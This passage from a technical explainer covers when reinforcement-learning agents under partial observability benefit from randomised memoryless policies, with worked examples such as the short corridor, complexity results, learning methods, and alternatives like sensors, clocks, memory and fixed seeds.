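Even where randomising helps, the agent rarely needs to randomise at every observation. With |*S*| observations and |*A*| actions, each row of the policy table has |*A*| − 1 free numbers, because its probabilities add up to 1, so the whole table has |*S*|(|*A*| − 1). Montúfar and colleagues call an observation ambiguous if more than one state can produce it, and write *U* for the set of ambiguous observations. They prove that some optimal stationary policy lies in a |*U*|(|*A*| − 1)-dimensional face of the set of all policies.

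A face of that set is the part where certain entries of the table are zero, like an edge or a side of a cube. A policy in a face of dimension *m* has at most |*S*| + *m* entries above zero. Deterministic policies are the corners, which are faces of dimension 0. In an MDP no observation is ambiguous, so the theorem implies the familiar result that a deterministic policy suffices. In a POMDP the agent can always take one fixed action at each unambiguous observation, and it may need to randomise only at the ambiguous ones.

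The same authors apply the theorem to a small maze. The agent can move north, east, south or west, and it senses only the walls around it. Three cells send it back to the start, and only one of these gives a reward. Two other cells, 3 and 9, look identical. If the agent always takes the same action in both, it loops and never reaches the reward, so it has to choose between east and west at random. With ten observations and four actions, a policy has 30 free numbers. Only two observations are ambiguous, so once the designer has chosen fixed actions for the other eight, only 2 × 3 = 6 free numbers remain. At most 16 of the 40 entries in the resulting policy table would be non-zero, and an auditor could read eight of its ten rows as plain instructions.

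To show that the bound can't be lowered in general, the paper uses a combination-lock problem. The agent has *K* actions and passes through *K* + 1 positions that all look the same. At each of the first *K* positions, only one action moves it forward, and that action is different for each position. Every other action sends it back to the start. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the last position and then starts again. A policy that leaves out any of the *K* actions never reaches the last position, so the best policy must give every action some probability.

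| Actions | Best probabilities, in the order of use | Average reward per step | Average reward if the agent sees its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.146 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.27, 0.35, 0.38 | 0.026 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.21, 0.25, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.003 | 0.200 |

The later actions get more probability because a mistake near the end loses more progress. Every deterministic policy earns nothing here, so an agent must randomise to earn anything. With four actions, randomising still earns less than a fiftieth of what an agent that can see its position would earn. Proof that a policy has to randomise is therefore not evidence that it performs well.

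Montúfar and Rauh later proved a finer bound. If at most *k* states can produce an observation, some optimal policy chooses among at most *k* actions there. To prove this, they look for a new row of probabilities that does at least as well as the old one in all *k* states. They maximise the return in one state and treat the other *k* − 1 as conditions to satisfy. This is a linear problem with *k* − 1 such conditions, so it has a best solution with at most *k* non-zero probabilities. In the maze, two cells look alike, so the bound allows two actions there, which matches the choice between east and west.

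The finer bound also corrects the earlier paper's claim that its bound is tight for any numbers of states, observations and actions. With two states, one observation and three actions, the 2015 theorem allows for all three actions, so if its bound were tight, some problem of this size would need all three. The 2017 theorem shows that two always suffice. The combination lock is unaffected because it has more positions than actions.

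Both bounds depend on how many states are possible given an observation, regardless of how likely each state is. If a faulty sensor has even a tiny chance of reading "hall" anywhere in the building, every state is compatible with "hall" and the bounds may permit a mixture of all the actions. The bounds also guarantee only that at least one optimal policy stays within the limit; others may randomise more. For long-run average reward, Montúfar and Rauh also assume that, under any policy, the agent can reach every state from every other and is not locked into a fixed cycle. Without this assumption, an optimal policy may not exist.

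An auditor can still use the bounds to question a deployed policy. If the policy randomises at an observation that identifies the state, the developer could have it always take a single action there without losing any expected return, so aliasing does not explain the randomness. When aliasing does justify randomising, Montúfar and Rauh point out that the actions in the mixture need not be the ones the agent would take if it knew the state, so an auditor can't read them as a list of the right actions for each possible state.

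### Other reasons to randomise

The averaging argument applies only when the aim is to maximise a single number averaged over runs. A designer with a different aim may want randomness even when the agent sees the full state.

Randomisation can help when there are several objectives. Feinstein and colleagues repeat an example with two kinds of cost and one decision. Going left incurs the first kind of cost at every later step, and going right incurs the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the deterministic policies have expected costs of (9, 0) and (0, 9). Choosing by a fair coin flip gives (4.5, 4.5), which no deterministic policy achieves. This policy is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy lowers one expected cost without raising the other. The costs balance only on average, since in each run one is still 9 and the other 0.

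A limit on an average can also make randomisation useful. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route worth 10 that uses 2 units of energy and a slow route worth 4 that uses none. If it may use 1 unit per trip on average and must always take the same route, it has to take the slow one. If it instead tosses a fair coin to choose the route for each trip, it meets the limit and earns 7 on average.

If the agent sees the state, one random draw at the start of each run works as well as fresh draws for balancing costs or meeting a budget, because the expected costs of a mixture of deterministic policies are the averages of those policies' costs. Under aliasing, only fresh draws help. A developer who randomises only to balance costs or meet a budget could therefore give the auditor a fixed rule for each run.

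Some objectives are not averages over runs. In *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) want to keep a system's probability distribution over its states concentrated. This makes sense when one measures the distribution itself, such as the concentrations of a drug in different parts of the body. They measure spread by entropy, which is highest when all states are equally likely. In a four-state example with an entropy limit of 1.092, a strategy that chooses one of two actions with probability 0.7 stays within the limit, while always choosing the same action exceeds it, whichever action that is. Many training methods instead reward an agent for the entropy of its actions, mainly to encourage exploration, whereas Akshay and colleagues want the system's states to be as predictable as possible.

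A designer also has reason to randomise when an opponent can learn a fixed strategy, or when the designer knows only that the environment is one of a list of candidates. None of these reasons depends on aliasing. A developer who relies on one should state it separately, because the auditor has to check it against different facts: a budget, a set of costs, a rival or a list of possible environments.

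### Signs of aliasing in data

A designer without a model of the environment has to look for aliasing in recorded runs. If the observations are Markovian, the current observation and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. With aliasing, including earlier steps usually improves the prediction. In the two-state example, the observation never changes, but the designer can predict each reward from the current and previous actions.

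*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) turns the idea into a score between 0 and 1. A flexible statistical model first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler models then predict the remaining errors, one with the two previous steps as extra input and one without. The score is the fraction by which the extra input reduces the prediction error. If the error is 0.50 without the history and 0.40 with it, the score is 0.2.

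Mysore tested the score on six simulated control tasks by adding noise that was correlated over time, which gives the history predictive power. As this correlation grew stronger, the score rose in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, mostly in walking and running tasks with many sensor readings, and fell in 8. Mysore attributes the failures to the flexible model, which in tasks with few readings had already accounted for the pattern that the later comparison was meant to find. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the observations are Markovian. The method also predicts only observations, not rewards, so it would give the two-state example a score of zero. Mysore describes an older test by Shi and colleagues (2020) that has statistical guarantees but gives only a yes-or-no result.

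*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland et al., 2024) compares two ways of estimating the value of an observation. The Monte Carlo estimate is the average of the returns that followed the observation. The one-step temporal-difference estimate adds the next reward to the discounted estimate for the next observation, and so treats that next observation as a state. A parameter λ moves between the two methods, from 0 for the one-step estimate to 1 for Monte Carlo, and the lambda discrepancy is the difference between the estimates for two values of λ. The paper proves that this discrepancy is zero in every MDP and almost always non-zero in a broad class of POMDPs. Measuring it requires no knowledge of the hidden states.

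Their example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or a red square with equal probability, walks down a corridor and turns up or down at a junction. The colour indicates which turn brings the reward, but the corridor and the junction look the same in both cases. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If up is correct after blue and the agent always goes up, the Monte Carlo estimate without discounting is 1 for blue and 0 for red. The one-step method gives the junction a value of 0.5, because going up succeeds half the time there, and passes this value back along the corridor until blue and red are both worth 0.5. The discrepancy is therefore 0.5 for each colour.

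The test result depends on the policy that produced the data. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the junction, blue and red are both worth 0.5 by either method and the discrepancy disappears, although the junction is as ambiguous as before. The discrepancy also disappears for the coin-tossing policy in the two-state example, because its expected return is zero from both states. The words "almost always" allow for these exceptions, but they matter to an auditor because a policy that randomises to cope with aliasing can hide the aliasing from this test. Data from several policies, including some deterministic ones, give a better chance of finding it.

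Even if a test finds aliasing, randomising may not help. In the T-shaped maze, all the corridor squares look the same, but the best action is the same in each. The two versions of the junction need opposite turns, but the agent reaches the junction only once per run. Tossing a coin there wins half the time, as does always going up, and only an agent that remembers the colour can do better.

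## How to find the best action probabilities

If look-alike states recur and require different actions, the designer has to calculate whether randomising helps and which probabilities are best. In a very small problem, this takes a few lines of algebra. For large problems, nobody knows a method that is both fast and certain to find the best policy, so designers usually settle for a policy that no small change improves.

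### The short corridor

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* gives a standard example (Example 13.1). A corridor has three squares followed by a goal, and the agent starts in the first square. All three squares look the same. In the first and third, "right" moves the agent towards the goal and "left" moves it back, except that going left in the first square leaves it where it is. In the middle square the two actions are reversed. The reward is −1 per step and there is no discounting, so the return is minus the number of steps.

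An agent that always goes right shuttles between the first two squares forever, and one that always goes left never leaves the first. An agent that sees its position, or counts its steps, needs only three. Now suppose the agent goes right with probability *p* at every step, and let *V*₁, *V*₂ and *V*₃ be its expected returns from the three squares. Then

*V*₁ = −1 + *pV*₂ + (1 − *p*)*V*₁,

*V*₂ = −1 + *pV*₁ + (1 − *p*)*V*₃,

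*V*₃ = −1 + (1 − *p*)*V*₂.

The first equation gives *V*₁ = *V*₂ − 1/*p*. Substituting this and the third equation into the second gives *V*₂ = −(3 − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and therefore

*V*₁ = −(4 − 2*p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The slope of this curve is zero where *p*² − 4*p* + 2 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is *p* = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, at which the agent takes 11.66 steps on average. The last two columns below give the average return after each action, weighted by how often the agent is in each of the three squares.

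| Probability of going right | Expected return from the start | Average return after "right" | Average return after "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −82.1 | −53.1 | −72.6 |
| 0.5 | −12 | −10.0 | −10.7 |
| 0.586 | −11.66 | −10.1 | −10.1 |
| 0.95 | −44.2 | −43.6 | −25.6 |

An agent that chooses each direction with equal probability needs only a third of a step more on average than one using the best probability, but an agent that strongly favours either direction needs many more steps.

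Many learning methods estimate the average return after each action and choose the action with the higher estimate, except for a small fraction of actions chosen at random to explore. If that fraction is one in ten, the corridor agent can only go right with probability 0.95 or 0.05. Neither is close to the optimum of 0.586, and neither is stable. When the agent mostly goes left, "right" has the higher average, so the method switches to "right", and then "left" has the higher average. At the optimum the two averages are equal, so comparing them doesn't reveal the optimal probability. The designer also can't keep only the more likely action, because always going right never reaches the goal.

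*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) traces this problem to Perkins and Pendrith (2002). They proved that such methods have a resting point if the agent's action probabilities change smoothly with its estimates. They also gave an example with no resting point, in which the agent switches abruptly to whichever action has the higher estimate. Even when a resting point exists, it may not be a good policy.

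### Several peaks, or none

The corridor's return has one peak, but other problems have several. This is because the discounted return is a ratio of polynomials, as Müller and Montúfar show. The shares of time the agent spends in each state solve a system of linear equations, one per state, and the solution can be written as a ratio of determinants. Each look-alike state adds a row with the same unknown probabilities, so it can raise the degree of the polynomials by one. With discounting, the corridor's three squares give a polynomial of degree three in *p*. Without discounting, a common factor cancels, which leaves the simpler formula above.

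A payoff polynomial of higher degree can have more peaks. Suppose a robot passes two identical junctions. Turning left at both earns 2, turning right at both earns 3, and anything else earns nothing. If the robot turns left with probability *p* at each junction, its expected payoff is 2*p*² + 3(1 − *p*)². This is lowest at *p* = 0.6 and rises towards both ends. A method that starts at *p* = 0.7 and takes small uphill steps will finish at *p* = 1 with a payoff of 2. It will stay there because any small change lowers the payoff, even though *p* = 0 would earn 3.

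Small steps can fail even under full observation. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes a grid with two paths. The left path gives small rewards immediately, while the right path starts with a penalty of 1 and later gives rewards of 15 and 20. Always going left has a value of 34.43, and always going right has a value of 142.47. But at every square on the left path, changing one action and then continuing as before gains nothing, so the usual methods can stall there. The paper proposes a "*k*-step" version of the gradient to address this.

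Other problems have no best probability. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three look-alike states in which the agent must choose "up" or "down" to reach a target. If it goes up with probability *p* < 1, its chance of success is 2/3 + *p*/3. Raising *p* therefore helps as long as *p* stays below 1, but at *p* = 1 the chance drops to 2/3, because in one of the states the agent has to go down at some point. At *p* = 0.99 it succeeds with probability 0.997, but when it needs to go down, it takes 100 choices on average to do so. Discounting removes the jump at *p* = 1 because reaching the target after a long delay is then worth less, so the return changes smoothly with *p*.

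### How hard the problem is in general

Anyone with a model of the environment can calculate the return of a deterministic memoryless policy by solving linear equations. Finding a good one is hard because there are so many. Deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy reaches a given target return is NP-complete. A proposed policy is quick to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case.

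Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that the same question is NP-hard for randomised policies, at least as hard as a problem about sums of square roots, and solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the problem (in PSPACE). They use the simplest case, an agent that always sees the same thing. The designer can find the best deterministic policy for this agent by trying each action in turn, so the difficulty comes from allowing it to randomise.

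Their proof of NP-hardness extends the idea behind the two-state example, where the agent loses by repeating itself. At each step, the agent names one point in a network where some points are joined by lines. It is penalised whenever it names the previous point again or one joined to it. Its best policy is to choose at random, with equal probability, from the largest possible set of points with no two joined. If that set has *m* points, the agent repeats itself on average once every *m* steps. Finding the lowest average penalty would therefore reveal the size of the largest such set, and finding that size is a standard NP-complete problem.

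The square-root problem asks whether √*c*₁ + … + √*c*ₙ is at most *d*, for given whole numbers. Researchers conjecture that a fast method exists, but they have searched for one since the 1970s without success. The problem arises here because the best probabilities can be irrational, such as 2 − √2 in the corridor. A designer can't write such a number out in full as a proposed solution, and comparing the resulting return with a target may require comparing sums of square roots. Vlassis and colleagues conclude that showing the randomised problem is in NP would settle several long-standing open questions.

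A sharper result is known for policies that must reach a goal with at least a given probability. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) treat the policy's probabilities as unknowns in a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left in it. They show that finding suitable values is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class of problems, called the existential theory of the reals, lies between NP and PSPACE. The result also holds for POMDP policies with any fixed amount of memory. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a survey of such problems, it holds even for chains that never return to a state, as long as the same unknown can appear in several places.

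*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) covers a less exact, easier problem: deciding whether an agent can get as close as it likes to certain success, as in the example with "up" and "down". As the title indicates, this brings the complexity back down to NP-complete.

Seeking only an approximate answer may not make the problem easier. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) reproduces a table of results according to which no efficient method can guarantee a policy close to the best stationary one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But Vlassis and colleagues point out that the approximation results they knew of covered only deterministic policies, and they leave the randomised case open.

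These results all describe the worst case, and the corridor shows that a particular problem can be easy. Junges and colleagues also cite a proof that the question can be answered in polynomial time when the number of unknown probabilities is fixed in advance. This makes the earlier bound on needed randomness useful in practice, because few unknowns remain if the designer has already settled the actions at all but one or two observations. An auditor's task is easier. Given the model and the probabilities, the auditor can confirm the policy's expected reward by solving a set of linear equations, although this does not show that no better policy exists.

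### Learning the probabilities from runs

If the designer has no model, the agent can learn from experience. Jaakkola and colleagues designed the first method below for an agent that knows only which observations and actions are possible.

1. The agent follows its current policy for a while. Each time it sees observation *m* and takes action *a*, the algorithm starts to add up the rewards that follow, subtracting the average reward per step from each. The mean of these sums is *Q*(*m*, *a*), which measures how much better than usual things go after that choice.
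2. The algorithm compares *Q*(*m*, *a*) with *V*(*m*), the mean over all the actions the agent takes at *m*.
3. It slightly raises the probability of the action with the highest *Q*, lowers the others to match, and returns to the first step.
4. It stops when no action at any observation has a *Q* above *V*.

The sums overlap and are noisy, so the algorithm at first discounts later rewards and removes the discount gradually as data accumulates.

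Their theorem explains why the changes must be small. If the policy moves a fraction ε of the way towards one that looks better, the average reward changes by ε times the expected improvement, plus a remainder of order ε². The remainder arises partly because changing the policy changes which hidden states the agent is in when it sees each observation. It is negligible when ε is small enough, but can outweigh the improvement when ε is large. In the corridor at *p* = 0.5, "right" has the higher average return. Moving to *p* = 0.55 shortens the average run from 12 steps to 11.7, but at *p* = 1 the agent never arrives. The method is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, so in the problem with two junctions it could still finish at the payoff of 2.

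Policy-gradient methods also climb in small steps, but adjust all the probabilities at once through a set of unrestricted numbers θ. A common choice is

π(*a* | *o*) = exp(θ(*o*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(θ(*o*, *b*)),

which always gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. After a run, the method raises the θ of choices that good returns followed and lowers the θ of the rest. Averaged over many runs, these adjustments follow the gradient, the direction in which the expected return rises fastest. In the corridor at *p* = 0.5, the slope with respect to *p* is the average number of steps (12) times the difference between the two actions' average returns (2/3), which makes 8. Raising *p* by 0.01 therefore shortens the run by about 0.08 steps.

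*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025; first published in 2000) presents an algorithm that estimates this gradient from a single long run, with no knowledge of the hidden state. Its one setting, β, lies between 0 and 1 and controls how far back a reward counts in favour of earlier choices. A higher β gives less biased but noisier estimates. This method, too, finds only local optima.

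The formula with exponentials never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. If the best policy is deterministic, training approaches it but leaves small probabilities on the other actions. An auditor who finds an action with probability 0.01 in a trained policy should therefore check whether the policy earns less without that action, because the small probability may be left over from training and unrelated to aliasing.

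Many current methods reduce the noise with a critic, a second learned function that estimates how good the agent's situation is. Aliasing can bias the critic. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates this with two dark rooms, one containing treasure and the other a tiger. An agent inside either room sees only darkness, so a critic that receives the same observation has to give both rooms the same value. This can bias its estimates for the doors outside, even though their labels give the agent all the information it needs to choose well. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* finds that a biased critic changes the points to which training converges, so the learned probabilities can be wrong even after convergence. If training takes place in a simulator, the designer can avoid this by giving the critic the true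 state while the policy still receives only the observation.

### Calculating the probabilities from a model

A designer who has a model can state the whole problem as a set of equations. In Müller and Montúfar's version, the unknowns are the fractions of time *x*(*s*, *a*) that the agent spends in state *s* taking action *a*, with later steps discounted. The return is then the sum of each fraction times its reward. One group of constraints makes the flow into each state match the flow out. In an MDP these are the only constraints, and they are all linear, so standard software finds the best policy quickly.

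Aliasing adds the requirement that the agent behave in the same way in states that look alike. For the first two squares of the corridor, this means that

*x*(1, right) × *x*(2, left) = *x*(2, right) × *x*(1, left).

Such products of unknowns turn the linear program into a polynomial one, which can have several local maxima. Müller and Montúfar used this formulation to solve a small navigation problem and derived upper bounds on the number of points where a search could stop. A follow-up, *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022), develops the approach into a solution method. Some polynomial solvers can prove that they have found the best answer, but they become slow as the problem grows. Faster solvers search locally and are no more certain to find the best answer than a policy gradient.

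A designer who can't prove that a policy is optimal can still restart the search from several different policies and keep the best result. The designer can also compute the best possible return for an agent that sees the full state, which no policy can beat. A policy with a return close to this limit must be nearly optimal, but a large gap may come from the missing information rather than from a bad policy. In the corridor, for example, the limit is −3 and the best memoryless policy gets −11.66.

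Carr and colleagues avoid the search by asking people to steer a simulated agent with a limited field of view. They turn the frequencies of the players' choices into action probabilities and use verification software to calculate how likely the resulting policy is to reach its goal safely. If that probability is too low, the software identifies the critical situations and the players play those again. The policy is not guaranteed to be optimal, but its performance is calculated, so it can be assessed without trusting the players.

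### The experiments of 1998

Jaakkola and colleagues published their method without experiments. In 1998, Williams and Singh tested a slightly modified version in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*. Their version updated the policy at every step and kept every action's probability at 0.02 or above so that the agent would continue to explore.

| Problem | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Learned randomised policy |
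|---|---|---|
| Two-state example, reward per step | −1 | close to 0 |
| Five-way rock-paper-scissors, payoff per round | −1 | close to 0 |
| Grid world, reward per step | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| Job queue, share of jobs placed | 87% | 95% |

In the two-state example, the agent's probability of choosing A started at 0.1 and rose to about 0.5. In the game, the opponent saw how often the agent had made each choice and played the best reply. The optimal policy gives two of the five choices a probability of 1/3 each and the other three 1/9 each. After 50,000 rounds, the learned probabilities were within about 0.01 of these values.

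The grid had 11 squares. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the trap and −0.04 for every other move. The agent sensed only whether it had walls immediately to its east and west, and one move in five slipped sideways. Randomising roughly doubled the reward per step. But Williams and Singh quote 0.12 per step for an earlier method with memory, so the randomised policy got well under half of the possible reward.

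The queue is the closest of the four to a practical application. Jobs of three types arrive at random, and each of three servers is fastest at one type. The agent sees the type of the new job but not how busy the servers are, and it loses a job if it picks a full server. The best fixed rule sends each job to the server that is fastest at its type. But half of all jobs are of the first type, so the server for that type often fills up. The learned policy sent about a quarter of these jobs to the server for the rarest type, and the share of lost jobs fell from 13% to 5%. A deterministic memoryless rule cannot split one type of job between servers.

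These results show that the method can find useful probabilities in small problems. The two-state example and the game were included because fixed rules fail in them, so the results are little evidence of how often such problems occur. Williams and Singh plot single runs, though they report that repeated runs gave similar results. They set the learning rates separately for each problem.

### How often randomising pays

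Randomising can improve a policy by too little to matter. *Multiagent Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2026) gives an example in which two agents head for the same target, and the aim is for either one to reach it as soon as possible. With the best fixed rules, this takes 3.308 steps on average. If the second agent picks one of its actions with probability 0.26, the average falls to 3.300, an improvement of about a quarter of one per cent. The example was chosen to prove that randomising can help, so it doesn't indicate how large the gains typically are, but it shows why the size of the gain is worth checking.

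Larger comparisons seem at first to favour deterministic policies. Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite one such study, published in 2023, against the general advantage of randomising. In its earlier version, *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, Cohen and Parmentier (2022) computed the best memoryless policy for each of 28 standard test problems with runs of 20 steps. They compared each policy with an upper limit on the reward any policy with full memory could achieve. In 20 of the 28 problems, the difference was at most 20% of that limit. The true loss may be smaller, since the limit may be higher than any real policy can reach.

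Cohen and Parmentier's policies, however, have a separate rule for each time step. Some deterministic policy of this kind is always optimal, so they can restrict every action probability to 0 or 1. This makes the calculation manageable because they can then replace the products of unknowns with linear inequalities. Their experiments therefore don't compare deterministic and randomised stationary policies. They do show that the current observation and the time step are often nearly enough, which is evidence against the older view that memoryless policies are useless.

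The results also indirectly limit how well randomising can do, because an agent with a clock can do at least as well as any stationary agent, randomised or not. If a problem defeats an agent with a clock, randomising won't solve it either. The agent needs memory in the "tiger" problem, for example, where it has to listen at two doors several times before it can safely open one. The best memoryless policy there fell short of the limit by 122% of the limit, which means it lost reward overall.

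Van Zuijlen and Antunes also give each time step its own rule. Their algorithm improves one step's rule at a time, working forwards through the run and then backwards. They compared it with a policy gradient method that could randomise, using randomly generated problems. On problems with five steps and two to ten observations and actions, the two methods' returns agreed to within 0.0001. The methods differed mainly in speed. On a problem with 200 states, 50 observations and 50 actions, their algorithm took 0.7 seconds and the gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same return.

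This is good evidence for their algorithm if a clock is available, but it does not show whether randomising helps without one. Fixed rules may also do better on randomly generated problems, because chance transitions tend to move an agent out of any state where its rule is wrong, whereas in the corridor a fixed rule traps it.

Neither study measures how often a randomised stationary policy beats the best deterministic one in realistic problems, or by how much. In a small problem, the designer can check by comparing a learned randomised policy with every deterministic one. In Williams and Singh's grid, the agent has four actions and has to choose at four observations, so a computer needs to evaluate only 4⁴ = 256 deterministic memoryless policies. If the learned policy beats the best of them, the gain is real, even if a better randomised policy exists. If it doesn't, the search may have stopped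 at a local peak, and the designer should try other starting points before ruling randomisation out.

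## Replacing randomness with memory, a clock or a fixed seed

A randomised policy that beats every deterministic memoryless rule may still perform worse than an agent with slightly more information. The designer can add a sensor, a clock or a few bits of memory, or can fix the random draws in advance. In the corridor with three look-alike squares, any of these can bring the robot to the goal in three steps, while the best randomised policy takes 11.66 on average. The options differ in the resources they need and in what happens when a move or a sensor fails.

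### Adding a sensor

Adding a sensor reduces the aliasing directly. The sensor only needs to distinguish states that require different actions. In the corridor, the designer can paint a mark on the middle square and have the robot go left on the mark and right elsewhere. The first and third squares still look the same, but "right" is correct in both.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* points out that a designer often can't change how an environment behaves but can measure it better, and it gives a way to score a sensor. Someone guesses the state from a single observation, and the score is the highest probability of a correct guess that they can guarantee whatever the true state is. The corridor scores 1/3 without the mark and 1/2 with it. The robot behaves perfectly at 1/2, so a low score does not prove that a fixed rule will do badly. The score measures how well the observation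 identifies the state, and the robot can choose the right action without knowing the state exactly.

If the sensor misreads one square in ten, independently each time, the robot takes 3.6 steps on average. If dirt covers the mark permanently, the robot goes right at every step and never arrives. The designer can prevent this by keeping some randomness. A robot that does the opposite of its rule one time in ten takes an average of 3.6 steps when the sensor works and 24.4 when dirt covers the mark.

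### Adding a clock

With a clock, the robot can follow the list "right, left, right" and reach the goal in three steps. A clock needs few resources, but the list works only if the robot starts in the first square and every move succeeds. The table shows what happens if one move in ten fails and leaves the robot where it was.

| Rule | Average steps if every move works | Average steps if one move in ten fails |
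|---|---|---|
| Best randomised policy | 11.66 | 12.95 |
| "Right, left, right", repeated | 3 | 5.5 |
| Right and left in turn | 3 | 4.3 |
| Best action for the true square | 3 | 3.3 |

The two lists begin with the same three moves but recover differently when the robot is out of step. A robot that starts the three-step list in the middle square moves to the first square, bumps into the wall and comes back, repeating this until another move happens to fail. A robot that alternates reaches the goal within six more steps from any square. A designer who replaces randomness with a clock should therefore test the plan with the robot out of step.

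A clock that repeatedly counts to a small number *L* gives a periodic policy, which uses *L* rules in rotation. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* tests such policies on an endless row of numbered squares where the agent sees only whether its square is odd or even. One action is correct in squares 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time, and the other action is correct everywhere else. A correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. An agent that knows its position earns 10. The best deterministic stationary policy earns 4.02, and the best periodic policies earn 7.48 with period 3 and 9.61 with period 9.

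A longer period isn't always better. With period 4, the best policy earns only 6.18. An agent can use a period-3 policy when its clock counts to 6 or 9, but not when it counts to 4. The paper also reports a coarse search of the randomised stationary policies for this problem, which found a negligible gain over the deterministic ones. This suggests that a clock can help a great deal even when randomising barely does.

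Another of the paper's examples uses a clock to store information. The maze is T-shaped, like the one with the blue and red squares, but its corridor has 2*n* squares. An agent that remembers only its recent observations and actions must keep more than 2*n* of them to recall the signal at the start. A deterministic agent with a three-step clock succeeds for any *n*. It walks for two steps out of every three, and if the signal is "down" it waits one extra step before setting off. The signal therefore determines when in the clock's cycle the agent reaches the end of the corridor, and the agent turns upwards at one point in the cycle and downwards at the other.

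This agent encodes the signal in its timing, so a single failed move in the corridor makes it turn the wrong way. An auditor could read its whole rule from a 12-entry table and still mistake the pauses for wasted time.

Periodic policies can also be hard to learn. In a separate problem with six states, the best period-2 policy is worth 6.79 and the best stationary deterministic one 2.63. What the learning algorithm found depended on the behaviour that produced its training data. It found the best period-2 policy from one set of data, but from two others it found policies worth 1.06 and 0.53.

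### Adding a few memory states

A finite-state controller can react to the agent's observations as well as to the passage of time. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (2017) defines it as a set of memory nodes with a starting node and two rules. One rule chooses the action based on the current node and observation. The other chooses the next node based on the current node, the observation and the action. A controller with only one node is a memoryless policy.

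Two nodes are enough in the corridor. In the first, the robot goes right and switches to the second; in the second, it goes left and switches back. The T-shaped maze also needs only two nodes, one for each signal. Failed moves no longer matter there because the robot keeps its node until it reaches the junction.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give an agent a few bits that it can read and set, much as a person leaves a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work. The policy remains memoryless, but its input includes the bits as well as the observation. They describe a cart that drives back and forth between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot sense whether it is loaded. The cart sets one bit when it sees the unloading point and clears it when it sees the loading point. It drives right while the bit is set and left while the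 bit is clear.

A designer can let an agent change its memory bits in two ways. One is to add a separate action for each bit, which uses up a step whenever the agent takes it. The other is to let the agent choose an ordinary action and a new setting of all the bits together, which saves time but multiplies the number of actions. With four ordinary actions and three bits, the first design has 7 actions and the second has 32.

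Memory makes the search for a good policy much larger. In Williams and Singh's grid, two memory nodes raise the number of deterministic policies from 256 to about 17 million (8⁸), because each policy assigns one of eight combinations of action and next node to each of eight combinations of current node and observation.

For some objectives, theorists know how much memory is enough. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) considers agents whose long-run average reward must equal 1 with certainty. If any finite-memory policy achieves this, one with at most 2^(3|*S*| + |*A*|) memory states does, where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions. Even with four states and two actions, this bound is 16,384. The proof uses the same idea as Peshkin and colleagues' bits. It adds the memory to the environment and turns each memory update into an action, so that a memoryless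 policy can match one with memory.

### Fixing the seed

A designer can also keep the randomised policy but fix its random draws in advance. The policy's value is an average over all possible sequences of draws, so some fixed sequence does at least as well as the average. However, a memoryless agent needs a step counter to follow that sequence. *Randomness for Free* (2010) extends this argument to runs of unlimited length, where the average covers uncountably many deterministic strategies.

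In the corridor, the best randomised policy goes right with probability 0.586. The robot reaches the goal in three steps if the policy's first three draws are "right, left, right", which happens with probability 0.586² × 0.414, or about 0.14. Roughly one seed in seven therefore produces this sequence, and a designer who tries seeds one after another will probably find one quickly.

A seed chosen without testing may lower the return. In the two-state example with equally likely starts, a fair coin returns 0 on average. A fixed list of draws returns anything from −9, if it repeats one action forever, to 9, if it alternates. Half of all seeds do worse than the coin, and an agent that uses one of those seeds makes the same mistakes in every run.

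If the software restores the same seed before every decision, each draw comes out the same, and the robot always takes the same action when it sees "hall". This turns the randomised policy into one of the fixed rules it was meant to improve on.

The argument also weakens a common reason for randomising, which is to save memory. A pseudo-random generator stores a state that changes with every draw, so an agent that uses one already contains a step counter. That state usually takes up at least 32 bits, while the alternating robot needs only one bit. Randomising a policy in software therefore saves no memory. Saving memory is still a good reason to randomise in hardware that draws on a physical source of noise and stores nothing between steps.

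### One draw per run

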